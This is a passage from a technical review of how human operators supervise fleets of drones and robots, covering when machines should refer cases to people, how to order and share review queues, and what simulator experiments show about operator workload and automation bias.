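For example, if a wrong decision about a truck counts as a loss of 100 units, a review counts as a loss of five and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the drone should refer any case where its own decision has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If delay from a long queue adds a loss of 15 units, the threshold rises to 30%. The threshold should be lower where errors are more harmful, so a single threshold for the whole fleet is usually a poor choice.

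Often the number of reviews is fixed in advance, and the task is to choose which cases to review. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with answers from language models, points out that only the ranking of cases then matters, so a score that puts the least reliable answers first works just as well if its percentages are wrong. Which cases belong first depends on the goal. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that for yes-or-no decisions, reviewing the cases with probabilities closest to 50% gives the most correct decisions overall, provided that the probabilities are accurate and the reviewers make no mistakes. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) compares the machine's expected error with the error that would remain after human input. By that measure, an image too blurred for a person to read is not worth reviewing, however uncertain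 the drone's output is.

A fixed number of reviews does not account for when cases arrive. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) examines this problem for social media, where Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms typically send a post to reviewers if its estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. When many borderline posts arrive or few reviewers are on duty, the queue becomes too long. At quiet times, reviewers sit idle while the software makes errors they could have caught.

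Lykouris and Weng's rule instead refers a post only if the expected harm of leaving it to the software is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting. The expected harm depends on how long people will keep viewing the post, much as the value of an answer about the truck depends on how long the truck stays on the road. In simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that did not account for the queue.

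*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the best threshold for referral changes with the queue. In its main experiments, a language model received one question per round, and human experts could answer only about a third of them. The penalties were 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. With these penalties, referral is worthwhile only if the model's answer has at least a 31% chance of being wrong, and this threshold rises as the queue grows. Accounting for the queue brought no benefit when experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but with slower experts, rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse.

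In the same experiments, Saketos and colleagues had each model answer every question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. This measure was misleading on medical exam questions. When all 20 answers matched, two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time, and below full agreement the share of matching answers gave almost no indication of accuracy. A rule that assumed the confidence was accurate had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best rule that learned from the experts' answers.

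Learning from those answers is difficult because experts see only the cases that the machine refers. If the machine wrongly classes a certain kind of case as one it can handle, it stops referring such cases and gets no more corrections. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the machine use the lowest plausible estimate of its accuracy until enough answers have come in. This generally increases referrals at the start, when the machine's reliability is still unknown.

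## Ordering the queue and sharing it among operators

In the calculations so far, each operator had a separate queue, and cases were mostly handled in order of arrival. A planner can often shorten the most important waits by changing the order or by pooling, which means letting several operators draw cases from one shared queue.

### Four rules for one queue

Suppose an operator returns from another task to find four cases waiting, listed here in order of arrival. Each deadline is counted from the operator's return, and an answer after it is useless. The harm from delay is measured in arbitrary points for each minute without an answer.

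| Case | Review time | Deadline | Cost per minute of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke near houses | 90 seconds | 160 seconds | 9 |
| Boat without lights | 30 seconds | 130 seconds | 1 |
| Possible swimmer in a river | 40 seconds | 170 seconds | 8 |
| Truck about to leave the road | 20 seconds | 70 seconds | 3 |

The four reviews take 180 seconds in total and the latest deadline is at 170, so whichever case comes last gets its answer too late. The operator could follow any of four common rules:

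- First come, first served keeps the order of arrival.
- Shortest job first starts with the case that takes the least time to review.
- Priority by cost of delay per unit of review time divides the cost per minute by the length of the review in minutes. This gives 12 for the swimmer, 9 for the truck, 6 for the smoke and 2 for the boat, and the operator starts with the highest.
- Earliest deadline first starts with the case that expires soonest.

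| Rule | Order | Mean time to answer | Total cost of delay | Misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | smoke, boat, swimmer, truck | 138 seconds | 46 | truck |
| Shortest job first | truck, boat, swimmer, smoke | 85 seconds | 41 | smoke |
| Cost of delay per unit of review time | swimmer, truck, smoke, boat | 108 seconds | 34 | boat |
| Earliest deadline first | truck, boat, smoke, swimmer | 98 seconds | 47 | swimmer |

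If the operator keeps the order of arrival, the truck waits 160 seconds for a 20-second review. Shortest job first gives the lowest possible mean time for cases that are already waiting, because each short review holds up the others only briefly. But it leaves the smoke until last, where delay does the most harm.

Reviewing cases in order of cost divided by review time, highest first, gives the lowest total cost. Comparing two neighbouring cases shows why. If the operator takes the swimmer before the smoke, the smoke waits 40 seconds longer, which adds 6 points to the total. In the opposite order, the swimmer waits 90 seconds longer, which adds 12. Repeating the comparison for each pair of neighbours gives the order in the table. Scheduling researchers call this ordering method Smith's rule.

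When all the cases are already waiting, earliest deadline first meets every deadline if any order can. When there is too much work to meet every deadline, it can be the worst choice. Here the operator spends 30 seconds on the boat, and the answer about the swimmer comes ten seconds late. If the operator skipped the boat, the answers about the truck, the smoke and the swimmer would all be on time.

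Deadline rules also seem to work less well when platforms differ in how quickly they need an answer. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) compares rules for a computer that sends instructions to many robots, and one of its tests used ten real robots. When all the robots had the same timing requirements, earliest deadline first did about as well as more sophisticated methods. When the requirements differed, a scheduler that simulated the next steps and protected the most time-sensitive robots raised throughput by up to 18%. Unlike a computer, a human operator has to recover the context when switching between robots, so the gain could be different.

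The best order also depends on how much time the operator has. Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings (2010), in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, calculated which of five drone search tasks one operator should do, and in what order. With 245 units of time, the best plan contained tasks worth 6.9, 5.1 and 0.4 points. With 400 units, it dropped the task worth 0.4 and added two longer ones worth 7.4 and 3.1.

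They then added data from earlier experiments, in which longer searches were less likely to find the target. The estimated chance of success was about half for a search of 64 time units and about a tenth for one of 118. The task nominally worth 7.4 points took the longest and had an expected value of only 0.8. A high-stakes case may therefore deserve a low place in the queue if the operator is unlikely to settle it.

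All four rules let the operator finish one review before starting the next. Interrupting a review can help an operator who is stuck, but it can also add delay. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014), pairs of people searched for victims with 24 simulated robots. When each person had 12 robots of their own, victims were on camera for an average of 103 seconds before someone marked them. When a beep prompted people to switch after 30 seconds with one robot, the average fell to 88 seconds. When the software forced the switch five seconds after the beep, the average rose to 129 seconds, perhaps because people had to work out what was happening at the new robot.

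### Cases that never reach the front

If urgent and other cases take equally long to review on average, putting urgent cases first shifts waiting to the other cases without reducing the average wait. With 36 platforms and reviews of 30 seconds, cases handled in order of arrival take five minutes on average. If the software marks half of the cases as urgent and the operator always takes those first, urgent cases get an answer in 79 seconds on average, and the rest wait almost nine minutes. If the software marks 80% as urgent, the urgent cases take just over two minutes and the others more than 16.

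If urgent cases fill all of the operator's time, the others never get reviewed, a problem known as starvation. This would happen to the boat in the example if a new swimmer or truck kept arriving before the operator got to the boat. Starvation also hides mistakes in the ranking, because nobody looks at the cases that the software wrongly marked as unimportant.

A common remedy is to raise a case's priority the longer it waits. Another is to reserve some reviews, say every fifth, for the oldest case. Both delay urgent cases somewhat.

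### Where the priorities come from

In the example, somebody had already set the loss from a minute's delay at eight points for the swimmer and one for the boat. In a large fleet, software has to make these estimates. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate how urgently each driverless car needs a remote operator, with 0 for safe and efficient driving, 5 for safe but inefficient driving and 10 for immediate danger. Each car sends a short message instead of camera images, containing its planned path, nearby map features and the objects it has detected, with their predicted movements. On a set of driving scenes, some with deliberately bad plans, the rate of intervention failures was 19.9% lower than with a standard model that received the information as text.

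Such a rating can expose a bad plan, but it depends on what the car has detected. If the car's software misses a pedestrian, the message leaves the pedestrian out, and the car may get a low rating just when it needs help most.

A similar problem arises when a fleet ranks referrals by the same classifier score that led to the referral. Suppose the drone's classifier gives the possible swimmer a 10% chance of being a person, and the software multiplies the stakes by that figure. The swimmer's priority falls from 12 to 1.2, so the case moves from first place to last and misses its deadline. But the drone referred the case because the classifier is unreliable on such images, so the 10% is also in doubt. It would be safer to rank by factors that don't depend on the classifier, such as where the object is, how long the case has waited and how much harm would follow if the worst interpretation were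 true.

Another approach is to learn priorities from the operator. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, watched which robot a person chose to control in a team of four, where people can still keep an eye on every robot. They fitted a score φ to these choices, so that the probability of choosing robot i is

P(i) = e^(φᵢ) / (sum of e^(φⱼ) over all robots j)

The software then applied the score to 12 robots and switched the person to the one with the highest value. In a simulation where the researchers knew which robot was the correct choice, the method picked it 79% of the time. A simpler method, which learned to tell chosen robots from unchosen ones, picked it only 32% of the time. It treated every robot the person had passed over as needing no help, when often another robot had needed it more.

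Twelve participants then steered 12 robots through a video game, sometimes choosing which robot to control and sometimes letting the software choose. The teams did significantly better with the software, and participants' average rating for ease of guiding the robots rose from 2.9 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. In a pilot, Swamy and colleagues had only highlighted the suggested robot, but this confused people, who preferred automatic switching. A test with real hardware used only three small robots, with one of the researchers as operator. The method also copies the operator's judgement, including any bad habits.

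*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) allocated ten supervisors to 100 simulated robots that were learning to walk or to turn a cube in a mechanical hand. Each intervention also provided training data. The software sent supervisors first to robots that could not continue, such as ones that had fallen over, then to those whose choice of action was most uncertain, and then to those most likely to fail. The exception was at the beginning, when it left fallen robots where they were because teaching the others improved the whole fleet sooner. Supervisors stayed with each robot for a minimum time to prevent constant switching.

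The return on human effort, which is the fleet's success divided by the human time spent on it, was up to 8.8 times as high as with the other allocation rules. However, the supervisors were trained programs that switched between robots instantly and always understood the situation. The advantage was small in a trial with four real robot arms and two people, partly because people often chose arbitrarily among several equally good ways to push a block. This left the robots uncertain which way to push, although they didn't need help. Ranking by uncertainty can therefore waste attention on harmless cases as well as miss dangerous ones.

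### Platforms that decide whether to ask

Any score calculated for each case separately can also put the wrong case first if platforms can sometimes solve their own problems. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study AI agents that share one human and can either ask for missing information or search for it themselves. They prove that no such score always puts the right question first.

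In their example, task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and has a 75% chance of being resolved without help. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should help A first. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5 and can't be resolved without help. Once C joins the queue, the person should help B first, although A and B haven't changed. A will probably be resolved while the person helps B, which leaves the person free for C. Helping A first would probably leave both B and C waiting.

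Wang, Liu and Wang propose a method that calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask. The method requires the probability that each search will succeed, and the study assumes that the person's answers are always right.

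They also found that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. If the agent finds the information itself in the meantime, it withdraws the question. Similarly, a drone that can continue its patrol while a referral waits could refer an object early, take a second look at it on the way, and withdraw the referral if that look settles the question.

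A platform could also decide not to join the queue at all, which queueing theorists call balking. In a classic model by the economist Pinhas Naor, a customer who finds n others in the system joins only if

R − n × C / μ ≥ 0

where R is the value of being served, C the cost of waiting per unit of time and μ the service rate. If an answer is worth five points, a minute's wait costs two and the operator finishes two cases per minute, a drone should join if there are no more than five cases ahead of it. This leaves out the delay that the drone causes to others, and the harm if it carries on without help and fails.

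In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018), five simulated boats learned when to balk, meaning not to join the queue for the operator. The boats monitored water quality at 30 locations and met three kinds of problem. Without the operator's help, a boat had a 90% chance of failure if its battery was low, 40% if it had to cross a dangerous area and 20% if it might lose its connection. Problems arrived almost as fast as the operator could solve them. The boats learned by trial and error over more than 4,000 simulated missions, with rewards for avoiding long waits and penalties for failures.

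Boats that could see the length of the queue spent up to 68% less time idle than boats that always joined it. Their average wait was 40% shorter than that of boats that learned without seeing the queue. Raeissi and Farinelli accepted some failures in return, because a failure in their simulation only added time. Balking would be much harder to justify if a wrong decision could injure someone. A fleet manager would also need a record of the cases that platforms did not refer to an operator, since the manager could otherwise mistake a short queue for a lack of problems.

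### One queue for two operators

Two operators who each supervise 30 platforms, with reviews of 30 seconds, have a utilisation of 75% and answer in two minutes on average. For 28% of the time, one of them is idle while a case waits for the other. A shared queue prevents this. With two operators, the mean time from flag to answer is

T = s / (1 − ρ²)

where s is the mean review time and ρ the utilisation. For the 60 platforms together, this gives 30 / (1 − 0.5625), which is 69 seconds or 1.14 minutes.

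The advantage of sharing disappears if it makes each review a little longer, because longer reviews also raise utilisation. At 75% utilisation, an increase from 30 to about 34 seconds per review is enough to eliminate the advantage.

| Utilisation | Separate queues | Shared queue | Review time at which the advantage is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 seconds | 32 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 50% | 60 seconds | 40 seconds | 37 seconds |
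| 75% | 120 seconds | 69 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 90% | 300 seconds | 158 seconds | 31.5 seconds |

Sharing saves the most time when operators are very busy, but that is also when they can handle the least extra work per case. Larger groups can handle more. Ten operators at 75% utilisation would answer cases from a shared queue in 34 seconds on average. If sharing lengthened every review to 34 seconds, the average answer time would rise to 46 seconds.

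A planner can use the saving to add platforms instead. If the mean time must stay at one minute, two operators can supervise 56 platforms with a shared queue and 40 with separate ones. If it can rise to two minutes, they can supervise 69 and 60, a much smaller gain. Powel and Morgansen (2012), in *Multiserver queueing for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles*, predict that shared queues let each operator supervise up to 50% more vehicles. They also model fatigue, comparing simultaneous shift changes with staggered ones.

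In the fan-out formula, each drone is permanently assigned to one operator. Bush (2015), in *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)*, modelled a military fleet in which any free operator team could take over any drone that needed a team. This performed better than fixed assignment and led Bush to a more general definition of fan-out that covers shared staff.

Queueing theorists have also found cases where pooling lengthens waits. If one operator does ten-second checks and another does five-minute diagnoses, merging their queues can leave a quick check waiting while both operators are busy with diagnoses. Keeping one operator for quick checks avoids this.

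### Why shared cases take longer

The formula assumes that operators are interchangeable and never need to talk to each other. In practice, they may have to hand over unfinished cases, and an operator who takes a case from an unfamiliar drone lacks the context that the drone's usual operator would have. Two operators may also work on the same case, or each may leave it to the other.

Gao and colleagues measured how much pairs of operators talked while controlling 24 robots. In 12 of the 24 pairs, each person controlled 12 robots, and in the other 12 pairs, both people shared all 24. The pairs who shared talked for an average of 178 seconds in a 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds for the others. The difference is about 8% of the session, which is below the 13% increase in review time at which sharing breaks even at 75% utilisation. Some of the talking was also useful, as the sharing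 pairs who talked more made fewer errors.

Duplicated and confused work was a bigger problem in an experiment reported in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien, 2010), where pairs of people marked the positions of victims on a map. When they shared 24 robots, they later deleted nearly half of their marks, compared with about 16% when each person had 12 robots. Software can prevent some conflicts between operators by showing who is working on what. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a label appeared on any robot that a teammate was steering, but two people could still try to take control of the same robot at once and then had to talk to decide who would steer it.

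Diffuse responsibility is harder to measure. People often make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Gao and colleagues simulated this by having one of two operators sometimes ignore the shared queue for five seconds when idle. The other operator then handled more of the cases. Fixed assignment divided the work more fairly when cases came evenly from across the robots, but sharing was still better when most cases came from one half of them. The software can counter loafing by giving each case to a named operator as soon as that person is free, so nobody can leave it for someone else.

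### Experiments with assigned and shared robots

So far, experiments have not shown that sharing clearly improves a team's results. In the largest comparison, 60 pairs of students searched a simulated office building for victims. *A Discrete Event Simulation Model For Unstructured Supervisory Control Of Unmanned Vehicles* (McDonald, 2010) reports that pairs who shared 24 robots and pairs who had 12 each did not differ significantly in the number of victims they found. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) describes a study of the same design and calls the effects of team organisation "equivocal". *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports that when people had to plan the robots' routes themselves, those with assigned robots searched larger areas but found no more victims. These publications seem to draw on overlapping data, so they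 shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

The experiments probably gave sharing little chance to help. The robots didn't report victims, so people had to spot them in rows of small video images. Wang, Lewis and Chien had expected robots to get stuck often and need whichever operator was free, but the robots explored just as much without help. The researchers thought sharing would help more if robots could report when they needed assistance, as platforms that send referrals do.

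Among the pairs who shared robots, some controlled all 24 together while others divided them up informally. Those who worked together found more victims and marked them more accurately, but missed more of the victims who appeared on camera. It's hard to credit these differences to teamwork alone, because eight of the 11 pairs who worked together had robots that planned their own routes, compared with three of the 12 who divided them, and automatic planning by itself raised the number of victims found from 12.3 to 15.9. Teamwork was still linked to victims found per area searched in an analysis that included the type of planning. But the pairs had chosen how to work, so the more capable ones may have preferred to work together.

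Gao and colleagues also found no significant difference in victims found, victims missed or errors. Sharing did reduce reported workload, especially for the more heavily loaded member of each pair. With sharing, the two members also differed more in how many victims they found, which suggests that the stronger one took over some of the other's work. In the simulation, when one operator worked several times more slowly than the other, missed victims increased less with a shared queue than with separate ones.

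Adding an operator may therefore increase spare capacity more than output. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in a simulated search for explosives. Each member of a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots than a person working alone. In the harder version of the task, with both bombs and mines, a pair found about 31 mines and a single person 28. People in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and felt less time pressure. The gain in mines was small partly because most of them were near building entrances and the rest were hard to find.

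Pairs of operators did best at finding mines when one person took over most of the minesweeping robots. For referrals, this would mean sending each kind of case to a specialist, which preserves context but loses some of the flexibility of a shared queue.

A team model by Mekdeci and Cummings, which McDonald summarises, gives each operator a separate queue and treats communication as additional tasks. It correctly predicted how long teams of three took to deal with targets, whether the targets appeared steadily or in bursts. But it assumes that operators notice each target immediately. McDonald's own model adds a probability that nobody notices a target, which matters for cameras that don't flag targets.

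Some pairs in Gao and colleagues' experiment compromised by dividing the robots in advance, by number or location, but helping each other when necessary. A referral system could do the same by sending each case to the operator who knows the platform and offering it to others only after it has waited for, say, 30 seconds. Operators would then lack context only on the cases they take over.

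## Simulator experiments on vehicle numbers and levels of automation

The wait times used to correct the fan-out formula come from one experiment with 12 people. Cummings and Mitchell had each of them supervise four identical simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat area appearing on a route, and answer occasional questions from a simulated commander.

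None of the participants had operated drones in service, but nine had flown aircraft, and nine were military officers or officer cadets. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that called for replanning and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

- manual: a table of targets, arrival times and next expected actions
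- passive: the same information as a coloured timeline for each drone
- active: the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- superactive: the timeline, with a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

With the first three versions, the operator had to give the orders to arm and fire.

### Waits with four drones

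Drones waited an average of 263.7 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed help, 81.5 seconds while the operator worked out a solution and entered it, and 35.0 seconds in the queue behind another drone. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

The software counted a problem as unnoticed if a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. Typically, the operator had forgotten to fire and left a drone circling over its target, or had let a drone fly into a threat area. Since the software recorded only what people did with the controls, it may also have counted cases in which the operator was studying the map and thinking. The waits varied widely, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds, almost as large as the average.

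The fall of 36% to 67% in predicted capacity comes from the harder session. The smallest fall, 36%, was with the superactive version, so the 30-second veto window helped but did not get rid of unnoticed problems. The window covered only arming and firing, so operators still had to notice when a route led into danger or a drone would reach its target late. They also did not always use the veto well. A companion paper, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2007), reports signs of automation bias among the operators who had it.

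For cases that a platform flags, an average of 264 seconds is probably too pessimistic.

### Why warnings of future workload made queues longer

The active version searched the schedule for times when several drones would need the operator at once. It highlighted those times and suggested moving one of the attacks. The operator then had to ask a simulated headquarters for permission. Approval was almost certain for requests made 15 minutes ahead and impossible for those made just before the deadline. Each request took five seconds, during which the operator could not send another. Moving one attack usually changed the drone's arrival times at all its later targets, and following a suggestion sometimes created a new clash.

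The forecast gave operators with this aid an extra task, perfecting the schedule, which they could never quite finish. They worked on it in their free moments and missed problems that their drones already had. Large queues then formed late in the harder sessions, when several difficult replans came at once. These operators needed less time per interaction than those with the manual table, but their drones spent just as long in the queue. In the harder sessions, their queues were also significantly longer than those of operators with the superactive version.

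With three people per version, one or two compulsive planners could have produced much of this result, but operators became similarly fixated in a larger group. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes simulations in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight and redirected them when the situation changed. They also received questions in a chat window, and the instructors repeatedly told them that answering these was the least important task. Many still answered every question before dealing with an urgent redirection. People who were still answering chat messages ten seconds after an urgent redirection alert tended to have lower overall scores, although the correlation was modest (−0.29) and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory.

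### One drone or two

Adding a second drone is much harder when the operator also has to steer. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) tested 36 student pilots, each with one drone and with two, in either order. The pilots flew to ten assigned targets and described what they saw there. On the way, they looked for camouflaged bunkers in the camera image and watched four gauges for faults. Each of the ten legs took five to eight minutes.

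A third of the pilots steered by joystick and read everything from the screen. Another third also steered, but heard their instructions and an alarm for each fault. The rest had an autopilot.

| Measure | Version | One drone | Two drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | Joystick | 57% | 40% |
| | Joystick with sound | 45% | 28% |
| | Autopilot | 92% | 79% |
| Faults detected | Joystick | 85% | 73% |
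| | Joystick with sound | 92% | 98% |
| | Autopilot | 93% | 83% |
| Time to detect a fault | Joystick | 7.2 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| | Joystick with sound | 3.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| | Autopilot | 8.3 seconds | 11.2 seconds |

Pilots with two drones on autopilot found more bunkers than pilots who steered a single drone. The second drone had no significant effect on how accurately pilots flew or how well they described the assigned targets. Pilots kept up their performance on the tasks they considered most important but did worse at searching for unexpected objects. An operator who has to steer and also review doubtful images may well make the same choice.

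The alarms kept detection times short even with two drones, which is encouraging for any system that flags its own problems. But in an earlier experiment with the same kind of simulator, summarised by Wickens and colleagues, alarms did not help while pilots were zooming in on a target and inspecting it. Similarly, an operator who is judging one referral may not respond to a sound announcing another.

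### Four drones with consent or a veto

In experiments published in 2002 and 2004, Ruff and colleagues tested how much a computer should decide when one person manages up to four drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reports that management by consent gave the best performance, the best situation awareness ratings and the most trust. Management by exception did worse, although it gave the best results in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

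The reliability of the automation may explain the difference. Cummings and Mitchell's computer armed and fired only when fixed rules allowed it. Ruff and colleagues also tested unreliable automation. An operator has to check an unreliable computer's proposals before each veto window closes, and with four drones there may not be enough time.

Requiring an operator's consent doesn't guarantee that the operator has judged the plan, either. The same review describes how Dunlap (2006) tested four, six and eight armed drones whose plans needed an operator's approval, and settled on four. Operators had become used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and with more automation they approved more attacks on objects that were not targets.

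### Where the ranges come from

The figures people quote for one operator, such as four to five drones or eight to 12, come largely from this review, which compared nine sets of results. Operators who had some help with navigation and approved the computer's proposals could supervise at most four or five vehicles. Higher numbers appeared only where software navigated without the operator or acted unless someone vetoed it. One of these numbers, 11, was for air traffic controllers, who don't judge targets. Another, eight, came from a demonstration with search munitions that supposedly detected targets and divided up the work by themselves, which no munition in service could do at the time.

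The reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, using studies that had other aims. In most of the studies, an expert observer judged whether performance was acceptable. The ranges are therefore rough descriptions of what people managed in particular simulators. They are also used well outside the settings they came from. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* gives a limit of 16 craft for simple tasks, but draws on work on air traffic control and remotely piloted vehicles because there was little research on spacecraft.

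Direct comparisons of different numbers of vehicles suggest that performance often declines at around five when each vehicle needs regular attention. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre had 24 people at the US Air Force Academy monitor three and five drones, and they did significantly worse with five. In a model based on a simulation of armed drones, also described in the review, fuel, missed targets and delays counted against performance. The best number was between two and four, with a marked decline predicted beyond about five.

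Operators may not realise when they have too many vehicles. In the task of collecting objects from a maze, Crandall and colleagues found that people with eight vehicles typically sent more than six into the maze within the first minute, although they could have left the extra ones outside. Towards the end, they overestimated how much they could still finish, and in the last minute they hurried to get vehicles out, often too late.

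### The evidence for the 70% limit

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) used the Tomahawk simulation to estimate how many missiles one person could supervise. They compared 8, 12 and 16 missiles, and performance was significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Mitchell cite this study and two others for the 70% limit.

The limit is useful as a warning, but it is less exact than it sounds, because three fleet sizes can't show precisely where a decline begins. The percentage also depends on what counts as being busy. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues measured an average utilisation of 44% and concluded that their operators were not overloaded. They counted time spent creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving weapons,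 replanning and using a chat window, but not time spent monitoring. The measure would therefore record 56% spare time even for an operator who spent all of that time watching the screen.

Keeping utilisation below 70% would also not have prevented the longest waits in the four-drone experiment, which built up while operators were doing nothing.

### Four vehicles with their own planner

In the MIT experiment, one operator was responsible for two unarmed drones, one armed drone and an uncrewed vessel. The vehicles bid for tasks, and each task went to the highest bidder. The operator decided which tasks to include in the plan, identified the targets that the vehicles found and approved weapon launches. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, the software notified the operator that a better plan was available for review. Each session lasted ten minutes.

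Only nine of the 31 participants responded to the prompts as instructed. The others ignored the planner or cooperated only some of the time, and did significantly worse. Cummings and colleagues compared the nine with one person who accepted every plan without changes. The nine changed about 30% of the plans. They found up to 50% more targets and covered up to 30% more ground than that person, but destroyed no more hostile targets. Once a person had marked a target as hostile, the software could apply fixed rules without further advice.

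Even these nine operators searched significantly less ground when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every two minutes. They were the best performers in the group, so the experiment shows what a cooperative operator can add but gives little evidence about the average operator. The 44% utilisation figure also applies only to these nine.

### Abrupt changes in swarm size

Most experiments keep the number of vehicles constant during a session, but in service the number changes as drones fail, run out of power or join from another mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested the effect of such changes on 34 people recruited online. The participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours moving across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental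 workload from 1 to 7.

In the first study, 16 people watched clips showing between four and 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. After a small increase, people rated their workload the same or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher. Someone watching ten drones therefore tended to report more workload if the previous clip had shown 12 than if it had shown eight.

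The second study had 18 participants and up to 24 drones, and the number of drones changed by up to 16 at a time. Changes of four produced a similar pattern in the ratings. With changes of eight or more, the pattern disappeared, but accuracy now fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues think that the effort of supervising a larger swarm carries over after a small reduction, and that a big change startles people into starting afresh.

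A simpler explanation for the small changes is that people rated every clip and may have stayed close to their last rating unless the next clip looked very different. Hunt and colleagues also compare averages without reporting significance tests. The results for large increases matter more in practice, because accuracy fell even though people did not report unusual workload for that number of drones. A supervisor who relies on operators to say when they are overloaded could miss the drop in accuracy.

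The task is also very different from reviewing referrals. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often detect a missing drone, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

### Results by job

The table also includes the search for victims by Wang, Hsu and colleagues.

| Job | Study | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and searching images | Wickens and colleagues | 1 or 2 | Second drone reduced bunkers found from 57% to 40% |
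| Searching images with an autopilot | Wickens and colleagues | 1 or 2 | Second drone reduced bunkers found from 92% to 79% |
| Assigning goals and controlling weapons | Cummings and Mitchell | 4 | Waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67% |
| Assigning goals through a planner | Cummings and colleagues | 4 | Best participants were busy 44% of the time |
| Assigning goals and collecting objects | Crandall and colleagues | 2 to 8 | Best scores with four to six |
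| Redirecting missiles | Cummings and Guerlain | 8 to 16 | Up to 12 were manageable |
| Watching a swarm | Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24 | Accuracy fell after increases of eight or more |
| Judging images only | Wang, Hsu and colleagues | 4 to 12 | With 12, people found twice as many victims as those who also steered |

The last row is closest to the work of answering referrals, and even there people had to search the images for themselves.

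### Students in short sessions and crews on long shifts

Many participants had relevant experience, but hardly any had practised for more than two hours with the system they used. A trained crew would recognise common problems and enter commands faster, so 81.5 seconds per interaction is probably too long for them. Training doesn't solve everything, though, as experienced pilots in the *FleetScape* experiment of 2026 knew much less about the state of their drones when they had ten than when they had five.

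Short sessions probably make operators look more alert than they would be on a shift. Wickens and colleagues note that people watching for rare targets commonly start to miss more of them within the first half hour, and most of these sessions ended within that time. Cummings and Mitchell also ran their simulation several times faster than real time, so a strike lasting several hours took 30 minutes. In the harder session, an event that required replanning came about every 2.3 minutes. Over a three-hour mission, the same 13 events would be almost 14 minutes apart. The operator would have more time for each event but might lose concentration during the long quiet periods between them.

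Experience may therefore shorten interactions, while long shifts may make operators slower to notice waiting drones. Delays in noticing caused most of the waiting in the four-drone experiment, so it would be risky to assume that trained crews can supervise more drones than these participants did.

Comparisons within an experiment are safer to apply elsewhere than its absolute numbers. An autopilot would almost certainly help a professional crew too, though perhaps by a different amount. People's willingness to work with the automation is harder to generalize. At MIT, the nine cooperative participants had no military experience, and participants with military experience tended to view uncrewed vehicles negatively. An armed force that based its staffing on the results of those nine would be planning for people unlike its own operators.

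## Experiments on false alarms and the response to them

Alarms helped pilots notice faults quickly in the experiment with one and two drones. But alert systems in service produce both false alarms and misses, which are real problems that trigger no alert.

Operators can depend on an alert system by acting on its alerts (compliance) and by turning to other work while it is silent (reliance). False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because an operator who has dropped other work several times for nothing will respond less quickly to the next alert. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because an operator who has found a fault without an alert will keep checking drones that the system hasn't flagged.

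### Why most flags are false when real cases are rare

Suppose that a fleet examines 10,000 objects a day and that ten of them are people in danger. The classifier flags 95% of these people and only 2% of everything else. If p is the share of real cases, h the share of real cases that it flags and f the share of harmless objects that it flags, then the share of flags that are real is

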